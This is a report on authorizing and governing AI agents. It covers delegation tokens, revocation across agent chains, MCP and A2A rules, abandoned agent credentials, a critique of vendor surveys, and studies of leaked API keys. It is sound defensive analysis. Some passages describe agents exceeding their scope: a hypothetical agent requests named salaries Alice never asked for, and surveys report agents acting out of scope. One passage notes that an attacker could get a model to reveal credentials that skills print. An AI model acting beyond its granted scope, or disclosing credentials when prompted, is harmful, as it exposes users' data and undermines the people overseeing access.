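Token exchange requires a call to the authorization server at every hop, which adds delay but keeps policy in one place. South describes macaroons and biscuits as alternatives for networks of agents without a central authorization server. Both are token formats that let a token's holder make a more restricted version without contacting the issuer.

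A macaroon does this with a keyed hash H, a function whose output nobody can compute without the key or run backwards to recover the key. For Alice's question it could work like this:

1. The payroll service has a secret key K. It creates a token with an identifier and the signature s₀ = H(K, identifier), and the token reaches agent A.
2. Agent A adds the condition "September or October only" and computes a new signature, s₁ = H(s₀, condition). It sends agent B the identifier, the condition and s₁, but not s₀.
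3. Agent B adds "October only" and computes s₂ from s₁ in the same way.
4. The payroll service starts from K, repeats the calculation and compares the result with s₂. If they match, it checks that the request meets both conditions.

Agent B cannot remove agent A's condition because it would need s₀, which it never received and cannot compute from s₁. The payroll service can verify the whole chain with only its own key. Biscuits use public-key signatures, so a service can verify one without the secret that created it.

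The hash protects only the conditions that somebody adds. If agent A doesn't limit the request to warehouse staff, agent B gets a valid token that covers everyone. The payroll service also has to be able to interpret each condition, and a list of conditions doesn't identify the agents that added them. South describes revocation and the fit with existing web standards as unfinished work.

### Cancelling one link

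At 09:03 Alice notices agent A behaving oddly and revokes its access. The sign-in service can refuse to issue agent A more tokens, but agent B's token can keep working until 09:05 unless Fernhill has built something to pass the revocation on. This is because Jones and colleagues define an exchange as a one-time event that does not tie the new token closely to the old one. Macaroons make revocation harder, because agents can create narrower copies that no central server has a record of.

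A separate problem arises when an agent receives work by several routes, because it gains the access granted through each one. Suppose Alice also uses agent C to check payslips and has granted it the October records of all 60 employees. Agent C also sends its questions to agent B. Before agent B narrows its own access, it can reach 30 records through agent A and 60 through agent C. Both sets include the warehouse's 15 records for October, so agent B can reach 75 records altogether.

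If Alice cuts off agent A, agent B can still read the 60 records it reaches through agent C, including all 15 that the budget question was about. That is the right result if she only wanted to stop agent A. If she wanted no agent to read warehouse pay on her behalf, she has to find and cut the other route too. An agent at the end of several paths has all the access that survives along any of them, so an administrator needs a map of the paths to know what revoking one link will do.

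The actor-chain proposal does not provide this map. It lets an authorization server issue several new tokens from one earlier state, but it does not define how to find the branches or merge them. Prasad and colleagues leave auditors to reconstruct a branched job from the server's records and timestamps.

South considers revocation across such chains largely unsolved and suggests two partial remedies. The Shared Signals Framework, a protocol from the OpenID Foundation, lets systems notify one another of security events in near real time, so a revocation at the sign-in service can reach the payroll service. A credential could also limit the number of operations it allows. An agent that makes five calls a second can make 300 with a one-minute token, so a limit of 20 calls restricts the damage more than the expiry time does.

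### What MCP, A2A and the newer drafts add

MCP bars servers from forwarding the tokens they receive, so if agent B reaches the payroll service through an MCP server, that server needs a separate credential. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), if the server acts as an OAuth client to the payroll service, it uses a token issued by that service's authorization server. These rules are part of the specification's fifth release, which went live on 28 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

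The ban does not specify how the server should get its own credential, a gap South identified in late 2025. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) reports that in May 2026 implementers still had to work this out for themselves, and that an open request on the MCP project asked for explicit support for token exchange. In the meantime, a developer can comply with the ban by giving the server one API key, but that key does not identify Alice to the payroll service.

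The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also addresses one confused deputy problem. Some MCP servers connect applications to an outside service using a single client identity for all of them. The outside service cannot tell the applications apart, so Alice's consent for one could give another access. The protocol therefore requires the MCP server to ask for her consent for each application that registers itself.

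Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in April 2025, covers the handoff from agent A to agent B. Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*. Each agent publishes an agent card, a structured file that lists what it can do. The calling agent sends a task to the remote agent, which returns a result. The two can verify each other's identity with OAuth and signed tokens. By 2026 A2A was in early practical use, but South finds that it leaves questions open when authorization has to restrict what the remote agent may do next. Agent A can confirm agent B's identity but has no assurance that agent B will stay within the October records.

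The IETF's OAuth group has been drafting Transaction Tokens for requests that stay inside one company. These short-lived signed tokens travel with a request from service to service. Each carries the user's identity and details of the transaction, and services along the way cannot alter those details. Fernhill could put "warehouse, October" in a token, and the payroll service could then refuse any broader request from agent B.

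The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG, helps when the next service has a different authorization server. Suppose Fernhill moves its payroll to an outside provider. mcp.directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained (2026)* (2026) describes how MCP uses the grant. Alice signs in at Fernhill, whose sign-in service issues an ID-JAG through token exchange. Her client then exchanges the ID-JAG for an access token at the provider's authorization server, without a consent screen. This works because the provider has agreed to trust Fernhill's sign-in service.

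ID-JAG is still an IETF draft, though the OAuth working group has adopted it. But Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, announced on 18 June that the MCP extension built on it was stable, and named Anthropic, Microsoft and the identity company Okta among its adopters. With the extension, Fernhill's administrators decide which servers Alice's agents may reach. This helps with inventory and with revocation when she leaves, but it also removes a screen on which Alice might have noticed an unexpected request.

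Two further drafts cover how tokens represent agents. The actor-chain proposal expires on 17 December 2026 and, like any Internet-Draft, is not a standard. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent a delegated agent across different kinds of token, or to record whether an actor is a person, an agent or some other program. A common format would save Fernhill's payroll provider from writing separate code for each customer's conventions. The April version of McGuinness's draft expired on 1 November 2026.

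### Does trust between agents need a new building block?

People who work on these standards disagree about how much is missing. Some argue that trust between agents needs a building block that OAuth, MCP and SAML, an older standard for signing in across organisations, do not have. Ibrahim and Li, researchers at Huawei, describe OAuth's limits in detail. The server fixes a token's contents when it issues the token, but an agent may come up with an action that nobody listed in a scope. A chain of agents needs several nested tokens, which adds overhead and still does not let the permissions adapt. They note that MCP's use of OAuth 2.1 improves security but does not change what a delegation can express.

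One proposal would treat delegation as a contract whose terms the system evaluates at every request. A term might be "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware". For example, Alice's contract with agent A could allow the agent to delegate part of the job under the same terms. The payroll service would then check the contract's current state instead of relying on a token issued earlier in the day.

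South would extend existing standards. OAuth 2.1 already works well for an agent that uses several tools inside one company while the user waits. Token exchange can narrow authority when the company runs the authorization server, and other standards can communicate revocations. South fears that vendors will build incompatible systems, which would also create several security models with different weaknesses. Fisher and Galluzzo at NIST lean the same way because they regard most of the faults as old ones. The IETF drafts take this approach by adding rules to token exchange without changing its existing meaning.

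Both sides want narrower authority at each hop and a record of who delegated to whom. They differ mainly on whether a token can hold that information or the receiver has to look it up. South concedes that current frameworks fall short across company borders, in long-running jobs and when one agent serves several people at once. Ibrahim and Li build their contracts on OpenFGA, an existing open-source authorization engine, and leave a company's current access rules in place. For Alice's question, which takes a few seconds inside one company, a well-configured token exchange with finer scopes would be enough. The case for a live lookup is stronger when an agent works for weeks while people change jobs and permissions.

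Others want decentralised identifiers for agents that work across companies. An agent creates its identifier from a public key and proves ownership by signing with the matching private key, so no company has to issue it. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, argue that central issuance depends on a registrar everyone trusts, which makes it a poor fit for agents that are copied and retired at machine speed across platforms that distrust one another. Anbiaee and colleagues report that the Agent Network Protocol, a less established rival to A2A, already uses decentralised identifiers.

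The identifier proves only that the same key holder has returned, and Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid identifiers at negligible cost. To learn that agent B belongs to Fernhill, the payroll provider needs a signed statement from someone it trusts, who then takes on much of the registrar's role. Their framework therefore adds layers, including one that ties an agent's actions to a responsible person for a limited time, and lets people keep signing in through OAuth.

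Fernhill and its provider can exchange keys when they sign their contract, so they gain little from decentralised identifiers. An agent that finds an unknown service in a public registry has no contract with it. South treats trust on first contact in this case as an open problem, because the service does not know the agent and the user has no basis for trusting the service.

### A verified chain can carry the wrong request

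Suppose Fernhill has deployed everything that works. Agent A and agent B have authenticated each other, the signed chain is complete and the final token gives access to the 15 October records. Alice asked for one total, but while preparing the budget, agent A read a planning document that included a request for pay "broken down by name". Agent A then asks agent B for a list of names and salaries to put in the budget file.

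Agent B can verify that agent A sent the request and is working for Alice. The payroll service can verify that agent B may read those records for her. Each check gives the correct answer, but neither receiver has seen Alice's question, and agent A's request is their only evidence of what she asked. Stronger authentication of agent B wouldn't help, because agent B does exactly what agent A asked.

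Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that a valid chain does not imply that the content of a request is safe or correct, and that recipients have to check the content under their own rules. Fernhill's payroll service could have a rule against releasing names with salaries to agents, but that would block any such list Alice did want as well as this one.

A Transaction Token has a related weakness. It prevents later services from changing the details of a request, so if agent A supplies those details based on a misreading, they reach the payroll service unchanged.

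The receiver needs evidence of what Alice wanted that does not depend on agent A's judgement, and one way to get it is to ask her. South describes a standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, in which the sign-in service sends an approval request to the user's phone while the agent waits or does other work. The message can describe the action, so Alice might read "Agent B wants to send names and salaries for 15 people to the budgeting agent" and refuse. This works for a few sensitive requests a day, but with hundreds she would soon approve them without reading.

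Google's Agent Payments Protocol has the user sign an instruction, called an Intent Mandate, before the agent starts to shop. The user later signs the specific purchase, or the agent signs it for the user if it meets the instruction's conditions exactly. This suits purchases because software can compare a price with a limit. But the question "How much did we pay the warehouse in October?" contains no condition that rules out a list of names. A program could compare the question with agent A's request, but it would have to interpret both, and it could misread Alice as agent A did.

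## What surveys say about unknown, unowned and abandoned agents

Fernhill can check tokens and delegation chains only for the agents it knows about. The agent that Ben built during a free trial was unknown to IT and unowned. It was also abandoned, meaning that nobody used it any more but its access still worked. These faults often occur together, but an agent can have one without the others. For example, IT may have a full record of an agent whose owner left last year, or the sales department may make heavy use of an agent that IT doesn't know about.

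### How an agent loses its owner

In March, Fernhill's warehouse tries out an agent that answers suppliers' questions about deliveries. Chloe, who looks after the warehouse systems, builds it on a cloud platform. She creates a service account for it, with one API key for the stock system and another for the shared mailbox. The trial ends in June because the suppliers prefer the phone, but nobody deletes the keys. Chloe leaves in September. When the personnel department records her departure, the sign-in service closes her account. The service account has no staff record, so it stays open. In December both keys still work, so the agent can use them if it is still running, and so can anyone who copied them.

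An AI agent's credential can stay valid after its project ends without anyone doing anything unusual. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* (2026), an article from a not-for-profit industry body, describes this pattern in projects that begin as temporary pilots, where the agent may be gone too. *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026) adds that the risk can grow in the meantime, because an agent that was harmless in January may have access to a production database by December.

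Ownership can also become unclear even when nobody has left the company. If an agent runs on shared credentials, or on access delegated by the employee who built it, colleagues may not know who approves changes to it or who should respond when it misbehaves. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) notes that investigators may then be unable to tell whether an agent is malfunctioning or working as configured.

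In a survey reported in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026), companies had paused 30% of their agent pilots indefinitely or formally ended them. Many of those pilots had credentials and access to production systems that nobody removed. Cleanup is harder when a pilot is paused indefinitely, because the team might resume it and so has a reason to keep the keys.

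### Where companies look for agents

Fernhill's IT staff could start with the sign-in service's list of OAuth grants, which shows the applications that employees have allowed to act on their accounts. The list would include Alice's reporting agent, but not Chloe's agent, which uses an API key and so needs no grant, or any agent that logs in with an employee's password. It covers only accounts that depend on Fernhill's own sign-in service. It also lists applications by name, and it may not be clear from the name that a language model is choosing the actions.

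Cloud platforms log who creates accounts and keys, and many SaaS products (software that a vendor runs for its customers) keep similar records. Fernhill would find Chloe's service account this way if it still had the logs for March. Activity logs are less helpful because an idle agent leaves no entries, and an agent that shares `svc-reports` with the export script leaves entries under the same name as the script.

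An endpoint scan searches the company's laptops and servers for agent programs and their settings files. It would find an agent on a developer's laptop, along with the MCP servers it calls. It would miss Chloe's agent on the cloud platform and any agent on an employee's private computer or a SaaS vendor's servers. It may also miss a home-made script that sends text to a language model, because the script can look like any other.

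In a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) ran for the security company Token Security, respondents had found unexpected agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%), language-model platforms (47%), SaaS tools with built-in automation (40%) and developers' own workflows (40%). Each of these places can be missed by at least one of the searches. The person who made an agent may also never have thought of it as a new program. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) gives examples such as a plugin, a setting in a SaaS product, or a quick script that gradually gains access to several systems.

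A company that uses every method then has to match the results. *AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports that most companies in another survey use three or more sign-in methods, so one agent can appear under a different identity in each system. Fernhill might count one agent three times and still miss Chloe's. Agent registers have the same problem. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), companies keep them in a separate database (60%), in the identity provider (42%), in an internal service registry (34%) or on an outside agent platform (17%). The figures total more than 100%, so some companies keep more than one register.

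### Who asked, and who paid

Most of the published figures come from five surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA). Baron (2026) is the fullest of the five reports. A different security company paid for each survey and wrote the questionnaire with CSA's analysts, who analysed the answers themselves.

| Paid for by | Run by | Date | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oasis Security | CSA | August–September 2025 | 383 |
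| Strata Identity | CSA | September–October 2025 | 285 |
| Zenity | CSA | September and November 2025 | 445 |
| Token Security | CSA | January 2026 | 418 |
| Aembit | CSA | January 2026 | 228 |
| Saviynt | Cybersecurity Insiders | Published January 2026 | 235 |
| Cequence Security | Enterprise Management Associates | Published 2026 | 202 |
| NewCore | Gather | November 2026 | 214 |
| No outside sponsor named | ISACA | Published March 2026 | More than 3,400 |

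CSA describes the respondents to all five of its surveys in the same words, as IT and security professionals from organisations of various sizes and locations. Baron's account of the method does not explain how CSA found them. People who volunteer for a survey about AI agents may work at companies that use more agents, or worry about them more, than most. Saviynt's *2026 CISO AI Risk Report* (2026) states a margin of error of 6.4 points, which is correct for a random sample of 235 but doesn't cover error from who chose to take part.

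The sponsors' influence is easiest to see in the choice of subject. Token Security sells software that finds unknown agents, and its survey's headline is about them. Zenity monitors what agents do, and its headline is about agents that exceed their permissions. Even when respondents answer honestly, a sponsor can get a headline that suits its business by choosing which question to ask and which answers to add together.

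### The 82% who found an unknown agent

CSA headed its announcement of the Token Security survey with the claim that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents in their environments". The survey actually found that 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so several times.

The 82% of companies that discovered unknown agents now know about those agents and may have already shut them down. The figure also depends on how thoroughly companies search. The other 18% may include both companies that have no unknown agents and companies that have never looked for them. A company that installs a discovery tool could move from the 18% to the 82% without adding any agents.

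The definition was also broad. Simko, writing for Token Security, describes it as an "AI agent or autonomous workflow" created without the security, IT or governance teams knowing. A respondent could reasonably have counted a scheduled script that copies orders between two systems, even though no language model determines its actions.

In the same survey, 68% reported high visibility into their agents. Since 82% and 68% add up to 150%, at least half of the respondents must have given both answers. Cloud Security Alliance analysts treat this as misplaced confidence. Similarly, most respondents to the NewCore survey were confident that they could list every agent, but Zorz reports that six in ten of those confident respondents had found an unapproved or unknown one in the past year.

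The two answers can still both be true. Respondents reported their current confidence but their discoveries over the previous twelve months, so a manager who found three agents in February and bought a scanner in March could truthfully give both answers. People may also understand "visibility" differently. The full report, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*, distinguishes "operational visibility" from "complete governance assurance". Someone can know enough to run the company's agents day to day without being sure that none is missing. A more demanding question produced a lower figure in *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 300 security executives by Okta, another identity vendor. Fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what those agents could reach or what they were authorised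 to do.

In two surveys, roughly half of the companies had no list of agents, or no reliable one, to check a newly found agent against. In Strata's survey, 21% had a real-time register and 32% had records that were not real-time, so 53% had a list of some kind. Another 32% planned to build a register within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. In the survey for Cequence, 47% lacked a reliable inventory.

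Neither result gives the number of agents missing from the lists. Zenity's survey comes closest, with 54% of organisations reporting between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. That range is too wide to be much use, since it puts an organisation with one such agent in the same group as one with ninety. Unsanctioned agents also aren't always unknown, because a security team can know about an agent it never approved.

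### Owners, identities and keys

The share of companies reporting an ownership problem ranges from 9% to 51%, depending on the question. In the Aembit survey, 9% reported no clear owner when asked which team decides how agents log in and get access. Security was the most common answer (28%), followed by development or engineering (21%) and IT (19%). Fernhill could answer "IT" to that question and still have nobody responsible for Chloe's agent. In the Oasis survey, covered in the Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), 51% named a lack of clear ownership or accountability among their most significant problems.

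Only Zenity's survey, reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), gives figures for the share of agents that have owners. In that survey, 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner, and 34% put the share between 26% and 50%. These figures probably overstate ownership, because agents that respondents don't know about have no recorded owner and are missing from the total.

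The survey in Baron's report asked how respondents' organisations typically represent an agent when it acts. Respondents could choose several answers: a workload identity (52%), a shared service account (43%), an identity of the agent's own (36%) and a human user's identity (31%), while 12% were unsure. The survey did not count agents, so it does not establish the report's claim that most AI agents "do not operate as distinct identities". A company with one agent on a shared account and two hundred with their own identities would appear in both groups. The survey does show that shared and borrowed accounts are ordinary practice in many companies, and 52% of respondents said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system.

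The Cequence survey results were more reassuring. 54.5% of respondents said they require a unique identity for every agent and enforce the rule, 32.2% said they require one but don't always enforce it, and only 3% said agents share or inherit credentials. Much of the difference is probably because one survey's questions covered companies' rules and the other's covered their practice.

On keys, Baron reports how often companies replace the credentials that agents use:

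- continuously or for each use: 20%
- daily or weekly: 17%
- monthly or less often: 21%
- rarely or never: 9%
- unsure: 33%

Among the respondents who gave a schedule, more than half said weekly or more often, which would be good practice if accurate. But the largest group of respondents did not know. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), reports this as a third of organisations not knowing. The survey shows only that a third of respondents didn't know, and a colleague in another team may have known. Also, 18% of respondents said their organisation used no agents. If they also answered the question about keys, they may account for part of the "unsure" group.

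In the Oasis survey, 24% said they need more than a day to replace or revoke a credential after a possible leak, and just over 16% do not track the creation of new AI identities. Researchers can check claims about keys by finding leaked ones and testing how long they stay valid.

The clearest evidence about abandonment comes from Token Security's survey. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents clearly document each agent's purpose and 68% review permissions, but only 21% have a formal process for retiring agents and 19% are highly confident that they retire them fully. Simko adds that 52% have a defined process for creating or introducing agents. The same people answered all these questions, so an unusual sample is less likely to explain the gap between 52% and 21%. The gap also fits Chloe's case, in which somebody set the agent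 up for a reason but nobody had a reason to take it down. However, the survey did not count the agents left behind, and a company without a formal process may still delete its old keys.

### Headlines and the answers behind them

Several well-known figures come from combining every answer except the strictest one:

| Claim | Answers behind it |
|---|---|
| 68% cannot clearly tell agents' actions from people's (Aembit) | Everyone except the 32% who can do so "very clearly" |
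| 92% are "not confident" that older identity systems can manage AI risks (Oasis) | Everyone except the 8% with high confidence; nearly half were "somewhat confident" |
| 86% lack or do not enforce access policies for AI (Saviynt) | 36% with partial policies, 32% still drafting, 10% with no plans, 8% who did not know |
| Agents exceed their scope routinely at "9 in 10 organizations" (Zenity) | Everyone except the 8% who said that agents never exceed their permissions |
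| 44% use static API keys (Strata) | Respondents who "use or plan to use" them |

The 68% figure is probably the most misleading, because 69% of respondents in the same survey agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the context or person that started them, 25% of them strongly. The survey could also have produced a headline that more than two-thirds of organisations can trace what their agents do. Strata's survey offered more specific answers: 28% could reliably trace actions to a person or system in all their environments, 46% in some and 9% in none, while 16% were unsure. Partial traceability was the most common answer, which neither headline would convey.

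Claims also become stronger as people repeat them. Oasis's survey found that 78% of organisations have no "documented and formally adopted" policies for creating or removing AI identities. That 78% includes any company with a written policy that management has not yet approved. The Cloud Security Alliance's own subheading shortened this to 78% that "lack policies", and VentureBeat reported that 78% have no documented policies. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported Strata's figure on static keys with the words "use or plan to use", but Strata Identity's own summary left those words out. VentureBeat described Saviynt's respondents as 235 chief information security officers, but fewer than half held that job.

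Figures sometimes disagree within a single source too. Saviynt's report puts the share of respondents who govern at least half of their AI identities like human users at 17% on one page and 19% on another. CSA announced that 85% of organisations in the Aembit survey use agents in production, although only 82% said they use agents at all. These discrepancies are small, but they suggest that differences of two or three points are unreliable.

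The surveys agree more closely when the combined answers are separated than they do in their headline figures. In Saviynt's survey, 50% had at least a partial policy on AI identities and access, and in Zenity's, 50% had at least partly documented their policies on agents. Fully adopted or enforced policies were less common, at 14% in Saviynt's survey, 22% in Oasis's and 31% in Zenity's. Saviynt surveyed only companies with at least 5,000 employees and counted AI assistants as well as agents, which may explain part of the difference.

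### Why one survey found 65% and another 47%

In the Token Security survey, 65% of respondents reported at least one security incident involving an agent in the past year. In Zenity's, which CSA ran only a few months earlier, the figure was 47%. If both had been random samples from the same population, the 95% margin for the difference would be

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 418 + 0.47 × 0.53 / 445) ≈ 0.065

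or about 6.5 points. The actual gap is 18. A rapid rise in incidents is not a convincing explanation, because the twelve-month periods overlap by eight to ten months. The wording probably matters more, since Simko's account of the Token Security question includes "autonomous workflows" and Zenity's figure covers agents. The two surveys may also have reached different kinds of people.

Saviynt's figure is lower again, at 33%, even though it includes contained near-misses, which should raise it, and all the respondents worked at large companies. In the same survey, 47% had seen agents behave in unintended or unauthorised ways, which matches Zenity's incident rate only by coincidence. In the Cequence survey, 65% had seen agents act outside their intended scope, but only 29% reported a measurable effect on the organisation. Acting outside scope can be as minor as sending an unnecessary email,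 which few security teams would call an incident.

The reported consequences are also easy to misread. CSA lists data exposure (61%), operational disruption (43%) and financial losses (35%) among the results of incidents in Token Security's survey, and adds that no respondent reported zero material impact. This last claim can be true only of respondents who had an incident, because 35% of all respondents had none. If the percentages refer to the same group, about 40% of all respondents had data exposed (0.65 × 0.61) and about 23% lost money (0.65 × 0.35). Simko nevertheless writes that one in three enterprises is reporting financial losses.

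These figures count companies, so they don't measure the rate of harm per agent. A company with one incident among 5,000 agents counts the same as one with thirty incidents among ten agents.

### What a respondent is in a position to know

The largest survey was run by ISACA (2026), a professional association for auditors and security staff, not by a vendor. It polled more than 3,400 people in these and related professions. ISACA still has an interest in the subject, since it sells courses and credentials in AI auditing and advertised them alongside the results. The survey covered AI systems in general, not agents specifically. Asked how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, 56% of respondents did not know, 32% said within an hour and 7% said longer. One in five did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm. According to IDM's *Most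 AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*, 39% of ISACA's respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting AI systems down.

Many of those people work in audit or privacy and would not shut down an agent themselves, so their answers don't show that their companies have no way to do it. Still, an auditor who cannot find out whether a shutdown process exists has found a fault in the company's governance. The poll supports the vendors' surveys on this point, and it does not share their sponsors.

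Surveys get more positive answers when they ask about confidence than when they ask about procedure. In the Aembit survey, 64% were moderately or very confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access, but two-thirds of NewCore's respondents could not cut an agent off in a single step. Companies with a named owner for every agent were almost three times as likely to have a single-step cutoff, although, as Zorz notes, the survey cannot show which came first.

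A change of wording can reverse the result. In the Cequence survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. In the Aembit survey, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than necessary. Cequence's respondents were assessing their own work, while Aembit's were responding to a warning about agents in general. In a more specific answer, 32.7% of Cequence's respondents said they set agents up with least privilege.

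Self-reports are therefore most useful for questions the respondent can answer, such as whether the company has an agent policy, which team is responsible, whether a retirement process exists and how confident the staff feel. Even with these samples, it is reasonable to conclude that many companies bring in agents without a settled way to retire them. Self-reports are less useful for counting unknown agents, because respondents can report only the agents somebody has found. Fernhill's IT manager could truthfully report an agent policy, a clear owner and no incidents while Chloe's two keys still give access to the stock system and the mailbox.

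## What counts of leaked keys show about credential lifetime

In one survey, a third of the respondents did not know how often their company replaced its agents' keys. Checking whether a particular key still works is easier, because anyone who has the key can try it, and researchers do this with keys that developers have published by accident. Most of those keys probably belong to ordinary software, so the results are evidence about keys in general more than about AI agents' keys.

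### Why agents get keys that never expire

The Fernhill developer who reused the export script's API key for the reporting agent could have set up OAuth instead. That would have meant registering the agent with the sign-in service and writing code to store and renew tokens, while reusing the key took one line in a configuration file. Fisher and Galluzzo at NIST say that long-lived keys are often the fastest way to get a trial agent working, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

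GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, notes in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that quick-start guides for popular MCP servers put API keys directly in the server's configuration file. This encourages developers to do the same. They then save the file with the rest of the project's code, which exposes the key if the project is public.

Replacing a key is harder than creating one because somebody has to make a new key, move every program that uses the old one, and check that each program still works before cancelling the old key. *Signed RL Environments* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, describes a test in which a billing service's key has leaked and the team's instructions for replacing it date from a time when only one service used it. The agent fails one of the checks if it cancels the key while another program still depends on it. Fernhill's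 developer could make the same mistake by updating the export script and then cancelling the old key, which would break the Monday report.

Keys also end up in build systems, in packaged software and with suppliers. GitGuardian analysed data that malware had stolen from 6,943 machines and found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. The company believes that many teams do not revoke leaked keys because they fear an outage.

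### How researchers find and test a key

GitHub is the largest website for storing and sharing code. Developers save their changes there in units called commits, and anyone can read the commits of a public project. GitGuardian scans these public commits for secrets, which include API keys, tokens, passwords and certificates. Some of its detectors look for the format of a particular service, such as the `sk_live` at the start of a key for the payment company Stripe. Others look for random-looking strings in a context that suggests a credential. Another program discards strings that only resemble secrets.

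To test a secret, the scanner sends the service a harmless request. For an Amazon Web Services (AWS) key, the request can look up the account the key belongs to. If the request succeeds, the key is valid. GitGuardian's *Validity checks* explains that some secrets cannot be tested this way, because the service offers no suitable request or is inside a company's network.

Testing whether leaked keys work greatly reduces the count. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about 10 million websites and found roughly 2 million strings that looked like credentials for 14 services, but only 1,748 worked. Most of the rest came from a loose pattern for GitHub tokens, which also matched tracking numbers and file fingerprints. GitGuardian filters its results more strictly, but its totals still include many unconfirmed secrets.

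### What GitGuardian counted in 2025

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The total grew because people made 43% more public commits, while the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6% (1.34 / 1.43 ≈ 0.94).

The size of the increase also depends on the detection software. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) counted 23.77 million secrets for 2024, but the company later improved its filter, reprocessed the old data and cut that figure to about 21 million, which makes the two years more comparable.

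Leaked secrets for AI services rose by 81% to 1,275,105, including 113,000 keys for the language-model provider DeepSeek. Agents may use these keys, but chatbots or students doing homework may just as well use them. GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services. Unless it also ran them on the 2024 commits, some of the increase reflects better detection.

GitGuardian's count of secrets in MCP configuration files is the most relevant to agents, which use those files to reach their tools. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets, of which 2,117 (8.8%) worked when it found them. Some of the other 21,891 may also have worked, because GitGuardian may not have been able to test them all. About a third of the working secrets were keys for three web search and retrieval services, and the theft of such a key mostly costs the owner money. Another 14% were connection strings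 for PostgreSQL databases, which can expose a company's records if stolen.

Coding agents can also publish keys themselves. Over the year, 3.2% of the commits that developers made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. This gap, which GitGuardian's summary emphasises, had closed by the end of the year. In GitGuardian's monthly figures, Claude Code's rate peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for people working alone.

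In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users add to agents. In a random sample of 17,022 skills from one marketplace, 520 leaked credentials, and 107 of those had credentials written directly into their files. The most common fault was debugging code that printed a credential. Agent software passes printed output to the language model, so an attacker may be able to get the model to reveal the credential. After the researchers reported the problems, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with written-in credentials, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the projects.

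Outside such specialised samples, nobody can tell which leaked keys belonged to agents. A key does not record which programs use it, and at Fernhill a script and an agent share one key. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) therefore concludes from GitGuardian's earlier count only that people who build agents work where many credentials are already exposed.

The main count also covers only public code. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 5.6% of public repositories (project folders) and in 32.2% of internal ones. It also reports that 28% of incidents occurred entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira. The company sells scanning for all of these places, so it benefits from high figures. Even so, the public count would miss a key that Fernhill's staff had shared only in a chat.

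### How long leaked keys keep working

In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and just over 64% still worked. The report's heading applies this figure to all "secrets leaked in 2022", but it covers only those that worked at the time. The web page for the report, GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), gives the share still valid for each year:

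| Year of leak | Still valid |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

If the groups are comparable, owners who revoke a leaked key usually do so early, and a key that still works after a year is likely to keep working for several more. The 2022 group fits this pattern: nearly 70% of its keys still worked in January 2025, and only about 9% of those stopped working over the following year. At that rate, half of the remaining keys would still work almost eight years later.

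Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* reports that leaked secrets keep working for a similarly long time on GitLab and Bitbucket, two smaller rivals of GitHub. In late 2025 the company, which makes the scanner TruffleHog, found more than 22,000 working secrets there and notified users and service providers. Six months later, 80.9% still worked. Many developers who tried to fix the leak had only replaced the key in the current version of a file, which left the old key in the project's history. Techzine reports that some GitLab keys from 2009 still worked.

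AWS keys on GitHub were about four times as likely to have been revoked as those on the other two sites. Truffle Security attributes this to GitHub working with service providers to scan every public commit for their keys. A key's lifetime therefore depends partly on where it leaks.

Demir and colleagues are academics who do not sell a scanner, although they used TruffleHog for their search. The working credentials they found had been visible for 12 months on average, and some for five years. They then warned the owners. Within two weeks, the number of credentials exposed on the websites had halved, from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After almost six months, 660 (56%) still worked.

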